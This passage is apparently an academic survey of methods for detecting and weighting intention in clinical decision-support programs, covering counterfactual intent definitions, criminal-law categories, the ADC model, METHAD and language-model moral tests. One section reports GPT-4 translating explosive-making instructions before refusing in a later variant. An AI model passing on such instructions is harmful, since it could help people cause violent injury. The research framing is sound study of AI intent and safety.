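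This formula does not include intention. The doctor who hopes for the 5% outcome gets the same degree of blame as a good doctor who gives the same infusion, and someone who diverts the trolley gets the maximum degree, 1, for the one death. "Blameworthiness" here is therefore much narrower than the ordinary idea. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat it as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, but give no formula for combining the three.

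### Guaranteeing the effect by other means

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) identifies a fault in the second stage of that definition. In its example, a program recommends videos and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep but does not intend the viewing that its recommendations cause.

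On one definition, an agent intends an effect of an act if some alternative act would be at least as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to produce the same effect. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to collect the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

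To apply this to sedation, we assume that the doctor values outcomes according to the invented figures used so far and that the alternative is present care, which scores 20. For each effect, we guarantee that it would also occur under present care, recalculate present care's score, and compare it with the score of the treatment the doctor chose. We consider the lethal dose on the shift where nobody can sedate.

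| Treatment and score | Effect guaranteed under present care | New score of present care | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titrated sedation, 78 | Pain relief | 100 | Yes |
| Titrated sedation, 78 | Lowered consciousness, if this is what relieves the pain | 80 | Yes |
| Titrated sedation, 78 | Lowered consciousness, if it is only a by-product | 0 | No |
| Titrated sedation, 78 | Early death in the same 5% of cases | 21 | No |
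| Lethal dose, 40 | End of pain | 100 | Yes |
| Lethal dose, 40 | Early death, if this is what ends the pain | 40 | Yes |

Pain relief without drowsiness is worth 100, so if present care provided it, sedation would have no advantage. An early death is worth 40, so guaranteeing it in 5% of cases raises the value of present care only to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 21. The two rows on lowered consciousness reproduce Lee's distinction between a means and a by-product, without anyone having to list the doctor's intentions.

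The result for the lethal dose depends on how the programmer draws the causal model. Suppose the drug relieves pain within minutes and the patient dies hours later, so the programmer draws pain relief as a direct effect of the drug. If her death were guaranteed under present care, she would then be in pain until she died, an outcome worth less than 40. The program would therefore classify the death as unintended by the doctor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that the result in a trolley case also depends on the choice of variables.

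The test distinguishes a good doctor from one who hopes sedation will cause an early death, even though their plans look the same. Suppose the second doctor assigns 100 points to an early death and none to the patient's comfort. Sedation, with its 5% risk of early death, scores 5, and present care scores 0. If present care carried the same risk, it would also score 5 and the doctor would have no reason to prefer sedation, so this doctor intends the death.

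Since many physicians report several intentions at once, the test also has to work for mixed motives. Ward and colleagues count a set of effects as intended together if guaranteeing all of them under present care would make it score at least as high as sedation, and guaranteeing only some of them would not. Suppose a doctor assigns 60 points to comfort and 100 to an early death. Sedation brings comfort and a 5% chance of death, so it scores 65. Guaranteed comfort raises present care only to 60, but adding the 5% chance of death raises it to 65, so the doctor intends both. If the effort of giving the infusion subtracts 10 points, sedation scores 55 and guaranteed comfort alone is enough, so the doctor intends only the comfort. The numbers are artificial, but it is sensible to ask whether the doctor would still start the infusion if the patient were already comfortable.

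Another refinement, from Ward and colleagues, works less well. It identifies the circumstances in which an agent intended an outcome by finding the smallest set in which guaranteeing that outcome would make an alternative at least as good. In the sedation case, guaranteeing relief for the 95% of patients who are not sensitive to the drug raises present care to 96, which beats sedation's 78. The set therefore leaves out sensitive patients, and by this definition a doctor who relieves a sensitive patient's pain did not intend to. The verdict reverses if the programmer adds the day of the week as a background variable, because some of the smallest sufficient sets then include sensitive patients. Adding an irrelevant variable to the model should not change what the doctor is judged to have intended.

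### Tests on a game-playing program and on GPT-4

The definition so far requires knowing the agent's utilities. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only to gain something.

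They applied the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the trained program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, which meant that it did intend to get the coin.

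Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user said "apple" but stopped once the user had said "banana".

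A third test had a less convincing result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added statement changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. The same difficulty would arise with a doctor who, when told that the patient is already comfortable, might also conclude that the patient is less ill than she thought. These tests cover only a few exchanges and do not show how reliable the method is.

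### Categories from criminal law

Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance money. The passengers' deaths do nothing to help him get it, so under all the counterfactual definitions he does not intend to kill them. Criminal courts would not accept that excuse. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on English and American criminal law, where an offender can be guilty of murder for a death that was only a side effect.

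- *Direct intent* covers a result the agent aims at, including any step necessary to reach it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit the victim intended to do so.
- *Oblique intent* covers a side effect that the agent regards as virtually certain, either from the act itself or if the agent's aim succeeds. If the bomb has only a small chance of exploding, the bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because they are virtually certain if his plan works.
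- *Recklessness* means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Oblique intent solves the problem with the lethal dose because the doctor knows that the patient will almost certainly die, whether the programmer models the death as the cause of the relief or as a separate effect. A 5% risk under titrated sedation is far below virtual certainty, so it does not count as oblique intent. But a ban on everything obliquely intended would be too broad. A doctor who knows that a drug will make the patient drowsy obliquely intends the drowsiness, even if it is an unwelcome by-product. Ashton also notes a proposed exception for someone who acts to prevent the very kind of harm in question, such as a father who throws his child from a burning building, and says that such cases come close to double effect.

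The doctor who read about the breathing disorder knew about the 30% risk, and so was reckless if taking it was unjustified. A doctor who had not read about it was unaware of the risk and was at most negligent. Ashton points out that a 0.5% risk matters far more when someone could die than when a window could break, so no single percentage can settle what is justified.

One clause in Ashton's formal definition of direct intent would give seriously wrong results in a hospital. It counts a result as an "implicit aim" if the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. A good doctor who freely chooses sedation knows that continuing the present care is less likely to cause an early death, so she meets every condition for directly intending her patient's death. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of how courts infer aims from conduct, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another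 person's head. But that inference is strong because the shooter has no other obvious purpose. A doctor who sedates a patient does have one, so a hospital program should leave the clause out.

### Measuring how hard an agent tried

Lawyers often have only an agent's behaviour to go on. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a method for this situation. It compares the probability of a harm under the agent's policy with the highest and lowest probabilities that any available policy would have given:

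```
intention quotient = (agent's probability - lowest) / (highest - lowest)
scope of agency    = highest - lowest
```

An intention quotient of 1 means the agent did everything possible to bring about the harm. If the scope of agency is small, the agent could hardly influence the outcome, so the quotient is weak evidence.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient is 0.73, but its scope of agency is only 0.18, below their threshold of 0.5. They therefore vary the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the position of the slippery stretch, and sometimes remove the truck. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient is 0.84 and the average scope reaches 0.50. They take this as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. A second driving policy ends with a quotient of 0.14,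 which they count as evidence against intention. A third stays at about 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the method gives no verdict.

For early death in the sedation case, the method gives titrated sedation a quotient of 0.05 and the lethal dose a quotient of 1. These values look right, but the low quotient for sedation depends on the lethal dose being an available policy. If the hospital excludes the lethal dose, leaving only present care and titrated sedation, then sedation has the highest available risk and its quotient rises to 1. Only the small scope of agency, 0.05, then prevents the program from flagging the doctor.

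The method also cannot distinguish an intended harm from a foreseen one. A car whose only aim was to arrive quickly might take the same risks with pedestrians as a car that was trying to hit them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they do not know what the agent believes.

### Training a program not to use a harm as a means

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if the causal diagram has a chain of arrows from the agent's decision, through the effect, to something the agent values. For example, a doctor cannot intend to free a hospital bed if the doctor's utilities do not depend on whether the bed is free.

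The same point suggests a way to design a program so that it gains nothing by causing a given effect. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed this method, called *path-specific objectives*, in 2022. The designer marks certain variables as delicate, such as a user's political opinions or a patient's survival. During training, the program gets credit only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through those variables.

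For the sedation case, we can mark early death as delicate and calculate every score as if the patient lived as long as she would under present care. The lethal dose ends her pain by killing her, so the relief doesn't count toward its score, and it scores no higher than present care. The program therefore has no basis for recommending the dose, even on the shift when nobody can sedate her.

But the program also stops lowering an option's score for the risk of an early death. Standard titration now scores 80 whatever the risk, so the program ranks it above lighter sedation, at 70, even for the patient with the breathing disorder. It would be better to cut only the arrow from death to the end of pain and keep the one from death to the loss of her remaining days. Standard titration then scores 78 at a 5% risk and 68 at a 30% risk, as before, and the lethal dose scores less than present care.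 This still requires a correct diagram. If the programmer has drawn pain relief as a direct effect of the lethal drug, the diagram has no arrow from death to the end of pain to cut.

### What can be known about a clinician

A program can calculate a doctor's intentions only if it has the doctor's utilities and causal beliefs, and if the doctor chooses nearly optimally given them. The beliefs are the easiest to get. The doctor can state how likely an early death is and how the drug relieves pain, and the program can check the answers against the chart and the guidelines. It has to use the doctor's own beliefs, even when they are wrong. If the pharmacy has mislabelled a syringe containing a lethal dose, a program that modelled its actual contents would wrongly infer that a conscientious doctor intended to kill the patient.

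It is harder to assume that doctors choose near-optimally, because they follow habits and protocols, get tired, and defer to colleagues and families. The definitions can give strange results when someone chooses badly. Suppose a doctor shares the patient's values but gives the lethal dose, valued at 40, when sedation, valued at 78, was available. Sedation was already the better option, so no outcome has to be guaranteed to make it as good as the lethal dose. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the doctor did not intend to affect anything, including whether the patient died.

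The utilities are the biggest problem. The doctor who hopes for the 5% is unlikely to report the 100 points, so the program has to infer utilities from choices, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do. Suppose that one doctor in 1,000 wants such patients dead. If all 1,000 would give titrated sedation, seeing a doctor give it leaves the probability that this doctor wants the patient dead at one in 1,000. If the doctor keeps raising the dose after the patient is comfortable, which the malicious doctor would do 90% of the time and the others 1% of the time, the probability rises to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. That would justify asking the doctor for an explanation, but more than nine in ten doctors the program flagged would be innocent.

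All three requirements are much easier to meet for the decision-support system itself. Its utilities and causal model are in its code, and it is designed to choose the highest-scoring option. An engineer can therefore apply Ward and colleagues' test to the program's recommendations. When an expected-utility program recommends the lethal dose because nobody can sedate, the test shows that the recommendation depends on the patient's death. The hospital can block any such recommendation without finding out what the doctor wants.

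## The view that agent, act and outcome can be scored and combined

A program that has established what a doctor intends must still give that intention some weight. Under the doctrine of double effect, an intended harm rules an option out, whatever its other merits. A program could instead score each consideration and combine the scores, so that a good outcome can partly make up for a bad motive, or vice versa. People seem to judge one another in roughly this way, and a program that adds up scores can produce a verdict in every case.

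### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model in 2014 to explain quick moral judgements. They think people separately evaluate the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and its consequences, then combine the three evaluations, mostly without noticing. The components match the three families of moral theory, which would explain why each family has some intuitive appeal. The model would also explain why people who believe that lying is wrong will accept a lie to a killer who asks where his victims are.

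If all three evaluations are positive, the model predicts a positive judgement, and if all three are negative, a negative one. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, also give formulas for some mixed cases:

```
good agent, good deed, bad consequences  -> positive judgement
bad agent,  good deed, good consequences -> positive judgement
good agent, bad deed,  good consequences -> positive judgement
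```

The last formula can be applied to the lethal dose on the shift where nobody can sedate the patient. The doctor is compassionate, the act is one that opponents of killing consider bad in itself, and the outcome, on the invented values, is better for the patient than her present care. The formula predicts that people will approve of the injection. A program that used it to give advice would permit an act that the doctrine of double effect forbids.

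### Experiments with a marriage and a hijacking

Dubljević and colleagues tested the model with two stories, each with a good and a bad version of every component. In one, a doctor tells a married man that he may have syphilis. The man has either been loyal to his wife or cheated on her, he either tells her the truth or lies, and he turns out to be either healthy or ill, with his wife showing the first symptoms. In the other, a thief with a gun hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him, and everyone else on the plane is either saved or dies.

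Participants recruited online rated, from 1 to 10, how morally acceptable the man's action was. The table lists how much the average rating rose when each component was good instead of bad.

| Story and design | Participants | Agent | Deed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, everyone rated all eight versions | 525 | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Syphilis, everyone rated one version | 786 | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
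| Hijacking, everyone rated one version | The same 786 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |

All nine effects were statistically significant, which supports the claim that people attend to all three components. But the weights differed greatly between the two stories. The deed mattered most in the syphilis case, and the consequences mattered most in the hijacking. Dubljević and colleagues think the higher stakes may explain this, but the stories differ in too many other ways to tell. A designer who wanted to copy the weights into a program would have to know which story a hospital case resembles.

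The experiments are also weaker evidence about intention than the size of the agent effect suggests. In the syphilis story, the agent component is the man's past fidelity, which is a matter of character. Only the hijacking story varies what the agent is trying to achieve, and the effect there was half a point, the smallest in the table. The consequences component has a similar problem, because whether the man had syphilis was already settled when he decided what to tell his wife. Participants who judged his action by the result were therefore partly judging his luck.

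More recent work gives even less support to a fixed set of weights. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge ordinary driving decisions, such as a parent stopping or speeding up at a yellow light while taking a child to school. About half read a description and the rest watched an animated video of the same events. A good driver raised the rating by 1.06 points in the text and 3.72 in the video. A good outcome raised it by 1.97 in the text and made no detectable difference in the video. Obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 1.66 in the video but lowered it by 1.37 in the text, which Cecchini and colleagues did not expect and cannot fully explain.

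In a second study, 146 students watched the scenes on a surrounding screen, and the driver's character again had the largest effect. Cecchini and colleagues caution that their characters were extreme. The bad parent, for example, was abusive, which may have distracted participants from the driving. Even so, the ethicists' results suggest that a hospital that took its weights from written case reports could get different weights from one that used filmed consultations.

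### Scores from −2 to +2

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, propose a scale for putting the model into a program. Each component gets −2 or +2 for a strong evaluation, −1 or +1 for a weaker one, and 0 if the information is missing. Suppose a program simply adds the three scores. For a compassionate doctor treating the woman with cancer, the scores might look like this:

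| Option | Agent | Deed | Consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titrated sedation | +2 | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Lethal dose | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Present care | +2 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The scores are invented, but they show that adding scores can let good consequences offset a prohibition. The lethal dose has the worst possible score for the deed and still ties with present care. If its score for consequences were +2 instead of +1, the program would recommend the lethal dose when nobody could sedate the patient.

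Using zero for missing information avoids a guess, but it makes a doctor whose motives are unknown look the same as one whose motives are neutral. A program could store "unknown" separately from the score, so that somebody could ask about the motive only when it is missing.

Coin and Dubljević would at first let a program decide only when all three components are good or all three are bad. They call these cases morally unambiguous, and they want researchers to establish that people from different groups and cultures agree about the components before anyone builds the model into software. This restriction also means the designer does not need to know the weights, because any sensible way of combining three scores with the same sign gives the same verdict. But doctors rarely need help with such cases. In the table, the program could approve titrated sedation, but on the shift where nobody can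 sedate, both remaining options have mixed scores and the program could not give a verdict.

It is also unclear what belongs in the agent score. Coin and Dubljević discuss a rescue robot in a collapsed building, and give whether a particular person is more worthy of saving as an example of a question about agents. That question is about the people being rescued, while the original model evaluates whoever is acting. In a hospital, this change would replace a score for the doctor's motives with one for the patient's worth, which few doctors would accept.

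An agent's character and intention can also merit different scores. A kind doctor who gives the lethal dose out of pity has an admirable character but intends the patient's death as a means, and a single number cannot record both facts. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) describes a design that keeps intention as a separate parameter, alongside the severity, utility and duration of the consequences. Intention represents deontology in that design, but it belongs to the virtue ethics component in the ADC model.

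In September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues still described turning the ADC model into a guide for self-driving cars as future research. Their participants judged human drivers, and the researchers want to test people who are driving or riding in a car before recommending any design.

### MedEthEx

In 2006, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described MedEthEx, a small medical program that dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help. It advised staff either to accept the refusal or to challenge it. From a few example cases with agreed answers, it learned which duty should prevail when respect for the patient's autonomy conflicted with the duties to benefit the patient and prevent harm. Its rule was to challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or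 a serious loss of benefit.

The Andersons also proposed checking such programs with what *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls an ethical Turing test, in which a tester gives the same dilemma to the program and to an ethicist and compares their choices. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that the Andersons' system did not get beyond an early prototype. They knew of no other attempt to build an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics before their own.

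### How METHAD works

Meier and colleagues wanted a program that could advise on many kinds of dilemma. They based it on principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced in 1979. Under this approach, doctors weigh beneficence (helping the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy and justice. The principles suit a program because they apply to many types of case and doctors can use them without first deciding which moral theory is correct.

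The program, METHAD, is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a small network in which every node has a meaning that a person has assigned. Some nodes stand for facts, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others for principles, such as autonomy. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections, and it reaches a recommendation in four steps:

1. The user's answers set the values of the input nodes.
2. Each of the other nodes adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, after multiplying each value by the weight of the connection. A negative weight lowers the total, so an expected loss in quality of life reduces the value for non-maleficence.
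3. An S-shaped function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.
4. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle, then reads the recommendation from an output node. There, 0 means strongly against the intervention and 1 means strongly in favour.

Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets and makes occasional random changes. A person can inspect the resulting weights to check, for example, whether a patient's capacity to decide has a positive influence on autonomy, as it should.

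### Which inputs carry intention

The form has twenty inputs. Meier and colleagues tried to include enough detail to distinguish real cases without making the form too long for a busy ward.

| Part of the form | What the user enters | Whose wishes it records |
|---|---|---|
| Health | The patient's present state and likely course without the intervention | Nobody's |
| Beneficence | Possible gains in length and quality of life, how likely they are, and which of the two matters more to the patient | The patient's |
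| Non-maleficence | Possible losses in length and quality of life, how likely they are, and the patient's willingness to take the risk | The patient's |
| Autonomy | The patient's capacity and whether she is an adult, how far an advance directive applies, and how well a surrogate knows her wishes | The patient's, sometimes through a document or a relative |

None of these inputs records what the clinician intends. The doctor who hopes for the 5% would fill in the same form as a good doctor and get the same number. A lethal dose would differ from titrated sedation only in how likely it was to shorten the patient's life and how it affected the quality of that life. METHAD encodes the patient's preferences quite thoroughly but, like an expected-utility program, does not represent the doctor's purposes.

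Meier and colleagues also left out justice, because countries disagree about how to distribute healthcare fairly and any formula would have committed the program to one view. The user therefore has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

### Agreement with ethicists

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on 69 cases from published collections, including disputes about abortion, minors' consent, advance directives and futile treatment. They decided against using court judgments because what is legal is not always ethical, and against public surveys because no questionnaire could include enough detail about each patient. Where a collection gave no answer, their own ethics team supplied the decision that a clinical ethics committee would most likely have reached. They also added copies of the cases, changing one value at a time, to teach the program which facts make a difference.

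Because there were so few cases, they split the set three times, each time training on two thirds of the cases and testing on the remaining 23. They trained ten versions of the program on each split and averaged the results. If outputs of 0.5 or more count as approval, METHAD matched the human answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of unseen ones, or about 17 out of 23.

That is a reasonable start for a proof of concept, but a program that always gave the more common of the two answers would also agree at least half the time. Agreement on unseen cases was 83% for withholding or withdrawing treatment, 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though the last figure rests on only three cases. Ethicists can also be wrong, so agreeing with them does not guarantee a right answer. Meier later compared METHAD with ChatGPT in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving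 Moral Dilemmas* and concluded that an ideal adviser would combine features of both.

An early version of METHAD made a serious mistake about patients who refuse treatment. The standard textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who understands the consequences and declines a blood transfusion. Most ethicists think doctors must respect that decision even if the patient will die, but METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high, which favored treating competent patients against their will. Many training cases paired a likely large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat. The program learned that association because the training data included too few cases in which a refusal overrode it.

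Meier and colleagues added more variations in which the patient's autonomy decided the matter. They report 92% agreement on unseen cases of treatment refusal, the highest for any type of case. When METHAD now considers a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment, its output first jumps because the benefit is so large, then falls once the refusal takes effect. The repair changed the weights but did not add a rule, so the refusal is not guaranteed to prevail in a case unlike those in the training set. A designer could guarantee that it prevails by stating MedEthEx's rule, which takes only a few lines.

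### The dispute over METHAD

In their commentary on METHAD, Coin and Dubljević object, among other things, that its output has no neutral midpoint, which they say biases it towards intervention. Taken literally, this bias is tiny, because it affects only an output of exactly 0.5, which counts as approval while anything lower counts as rejection. A better version of the complaint is that 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite recommendations even though both are borderline. Meier and colleagues partly deal with this by showing the user the number, so the user can see when a case is close. They could also have the program give no recommendation between, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

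Coin and Dubljević also object that METHAD counts outcomes twice, once under beneficence and again under non-maleficence. That seems mistaken if the user enters gains under one heading and losses under the other. Separate headings also let the program learn to give a harm more weight than a benefit of the same size, much as the harm penalty does. But they are right that outcomes take up a large part of the form, which includes little about duties other than respect for autonomy and nothing about the clinician's character. The early mistake about refusals is what one would expect from a program that gives outcomes too much weight.

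Coin and Dubljević also point out that two doctors may enter different values for the same patient's quality of life, which could change the program's recommendation. This is a real problem, but it affects the ADC model at least as much, since somebody has to decide whether a doctor's motives deserve +1 or +2. They propose testing scenarios on many groups of people instead of leaving the scores to one user. They also expect others to put programs like METHAD into care robots, whatever its designers intended, though Meier and colleagues say they foresee no unsupervised use.

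Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 commentaries on their project page, *METHAD*, and say they have replied to some of them. In the reply's abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into concrete criticisms of how they developed METHAD and discussions of the broader question of whether hospitals should use such systems at all.

### Whether the scores can simply be added

Adding scores assumes that each consideration makes the same difference whatever the others are. If a good intention is worth two points when the patient recovers, it must also be worth two points when she dies. The experiments by Dubljević and colleagues allow a direct test, because they include every combination of agent, deed and consequences. Their regression results for the 786 participants who rated one version of each story imply these averages:

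| Deed | Consequences | Syphilis: bad agent, good agent | Difference | Hijacking: bad agent, good agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.1 | 4.1, 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Bad | Good | 2.8, 4.3 | 1.5 | 7.7, 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Good | Bad | 4.7, 8.1 | 3.4 | 6.5, 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Good | Good | 6.0, 8.8 | 2.8 | 8.7, 9.2 | 0.6 |

If people simply added up scores for agent, act and outcome, the agent would make the same difference in every row of a story. In the syphilis case, that difference ranges from almost nothing to 3.4 points. The man's loyalty matters a great deal if he tells his wife the truth, but hardly at all if he lies and she falls ill. In the hijacking case, the agent's motive had a statistically significant effect only at the bottom of the moral scale. Because the pattern differs between stories, a designer could not correct for it by measuring it in one story and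 applying it to another.

The mixed-case formulas also fail in some stories. A good agent who does something bad with good results scores 8.3 in the hijacking story but only 4.3, below the middle of the scale, in the syphilis story. A program that relied on the formula would have predicted approval in both.

Evidence on whether the weight of intention depends on the outcome is limited. In the syphilis story, a good outcome made the man's character matter more if he had lied, but made no significant difference if he had told the truth. In the hijacking story, which is about motive, Dubljević and colleagues found no significant interaction between agent and consequences, but with only about 98 people per version, they could easily have missed a small one. Other studies have found different kinds of dependence. In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, neither the agent nor the consequences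 appeared to affect people's judgements when the deed was bad. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* reports that the effect of consequences on blame and praise depends on the agent's apparent character.

A defender of addition could reply that it works well enough on average. In the syphilis story, an additive formula accounts for 47% of the variation in ratings, and allowing for every interaction raises this only to 51%. In the hijacking story, the figure is close to 35% with or without interactions. Some departures from addition may also come from the rating scale, because an average of 1.9 has little room to fall. METHAD's S-shaped function could reproduce that effect. On the standard S-shaped curve, adding 1 to a total of 0 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but adding 1 to a total of 3 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98.

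The stronger objection to adding is moral. In 1988 the philosopher Shelly Kagan named the assumption the *additive fallacy*. Killing someone usually seems worse than failing to save them, but if that person is trying to murder you, either may be permissible, and the usual difference disappears. METHAD's mistake about refusals has the same structure. The benefit of a transfusion is normally a reason to give it, but if a competent patient refuses, even a large benefit is no longer a reason to override her. Similarly, under the doctrine of double effect, whether a doctor aims at an effect or merely foresees it matters only if the effect is a harm, so the weight of the intention depends on the outcome by definition.

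Adding the scores also means that a score for a doctor's character cannot change the ranking of that doctor's options, because it changes every total by the same amount. Suppose the doctor who hopes for the 5% is on duty, and the program lowers the agent score from +2 to −2. Every option in the earlier table loses four points, so sedation still comes first and the other two still tie. The character score changes the advice only if the program compares the total with a fixed pass mark. A pass mark of 2 would reject sedation, which now scores 1, and leave the patient in pain because of her doctor's motives. The agent score can affect the ranking only if it describes the intention behind each plan, which is the hardest information for a program to get.

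A program could instead learn how the considerations interact, but that takes far more data. Three components with five possible scores each give 125 combinations, and someone could conceivably collect judgements on all of them. METHAD's twenty inputs form 190 pairs, but its designers had only 69 cases. A hospital would do better to write rules for the few interactions it is sure about, starting with the rule that a competent adult's refusal is final, and to use scores only to compare the options those rules allow.

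## The view that moral judgement can be learned by language models

Every program described so far needs a person to translate the case into numbers, labels or equations, but a language model can start from the doctor's notes. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and its developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The text includes ethics textbooks, court judgments, clinical guidelines and many arguments about who was to blame for what. Supporters of this view think a model can learn moral judgement from the text and ratings, much as a junior doctor learns it from cases and corrections, without anyone writing down a theory.

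A language model that learned moral judgement would avoid several problems with the other approaches. Developers would not have to decide whether lowered consciousness is worth −20 or zero, the entry that determined whether a double-effect program would permit sedation. They would also not have to assume that considerations combine by addition, because a model can learn that a competent refusal outweighs even a large benefit. Doctors can discuss a case with the model in their own terms, and its replies can include questions such as what the extra midazolam is for. The drawback is that nobody has written down what the model learned, so researchers have to find out by testing it.

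### Levers and transplants

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten models 90 dilemmas, including trolley cases, medical trade-offs and choices between humans, animals and robots. The models came from seven developers and were fairly small, with about 4 to 26 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers tested each model on every dilemma with and without a ranked list of priorities to follow. One list put minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots.

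Four of the dilemmas involve sacrificing one person to save five. All ten models chose to divert the trolley with a lever in over 90% of runs. When the only way to save the five was to push someone off a bridge, nine of the ten chose not to act in more than half of runs, even when instructed to minimise total harm. Compliance with those instructions fell sharply when the model had to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for organs, and most models let the five transplant patients die.

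The models therefore respond to how a harm comes about as well as to how many people die, but they may not distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. The transplant case also differs from the lever case because the surgeon cuts the victim open, betrays a patient and commits a crime. A model that had only learned to avoid descriptions of violence would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that safety training discourages any output that resembles harm.

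Not all models reject pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave the utilitarian answer to this dilemma 92% of the time. It also revisits an earlier finding that a larger model, GPT-4o, tended not to endorse pulling the lever in the trolley problem. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer in 99–100% of runs, so a single prompt is a poor guide to which moral theory a model's answers fit.

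*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct test that varies whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it results from an action or an omission. GPT-4 and Claude-2 rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means, as people did. Avoidability had a larger estimated effect on people's permissibility ratings (0.24) than whether the harm was a means or a side effect (0.09). The result is decent evidence that a model can learn the distinction between means and side effect from text, but it is little evidence about the models a hospital would use now, because both tested models date from 2023.

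### Foreseen harms that models call intentional

A model that learns from people's moral judgements may learn patterns that a moral theory rejects. For example, people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good, even when the agent's attitude is the same (the Knobe effect). This conflicts with the doctrine of double effect, which requires establishing whether a harm was intended before deciding whether the act was wrong.

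In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested whether three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, rate bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. In one of their 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. Before fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to follow instructions and suit users, ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three models rated the bad ones as more intentional.

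If a hospital asked such a model whether a doctor intended a patient's early death under sedation, the answer might be "yes" partly because death is bad. Part of the problem may be that "intentionally" in ordinary speech can cover harms that someone knowingly brings about. The hospital could ask a narrower question, such as whether the doctor's plan would still have worked if the patient had survived.

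### Emotion, context and irrelevant detail

Clinical notes describe frightened patients, angry relatives and tired staff, so it matters whether these emotional details change a model's moral judgement. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added one emotion to short first-person statements, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". They then asked seven models to rate how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. In the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, positive emotions raised ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15.

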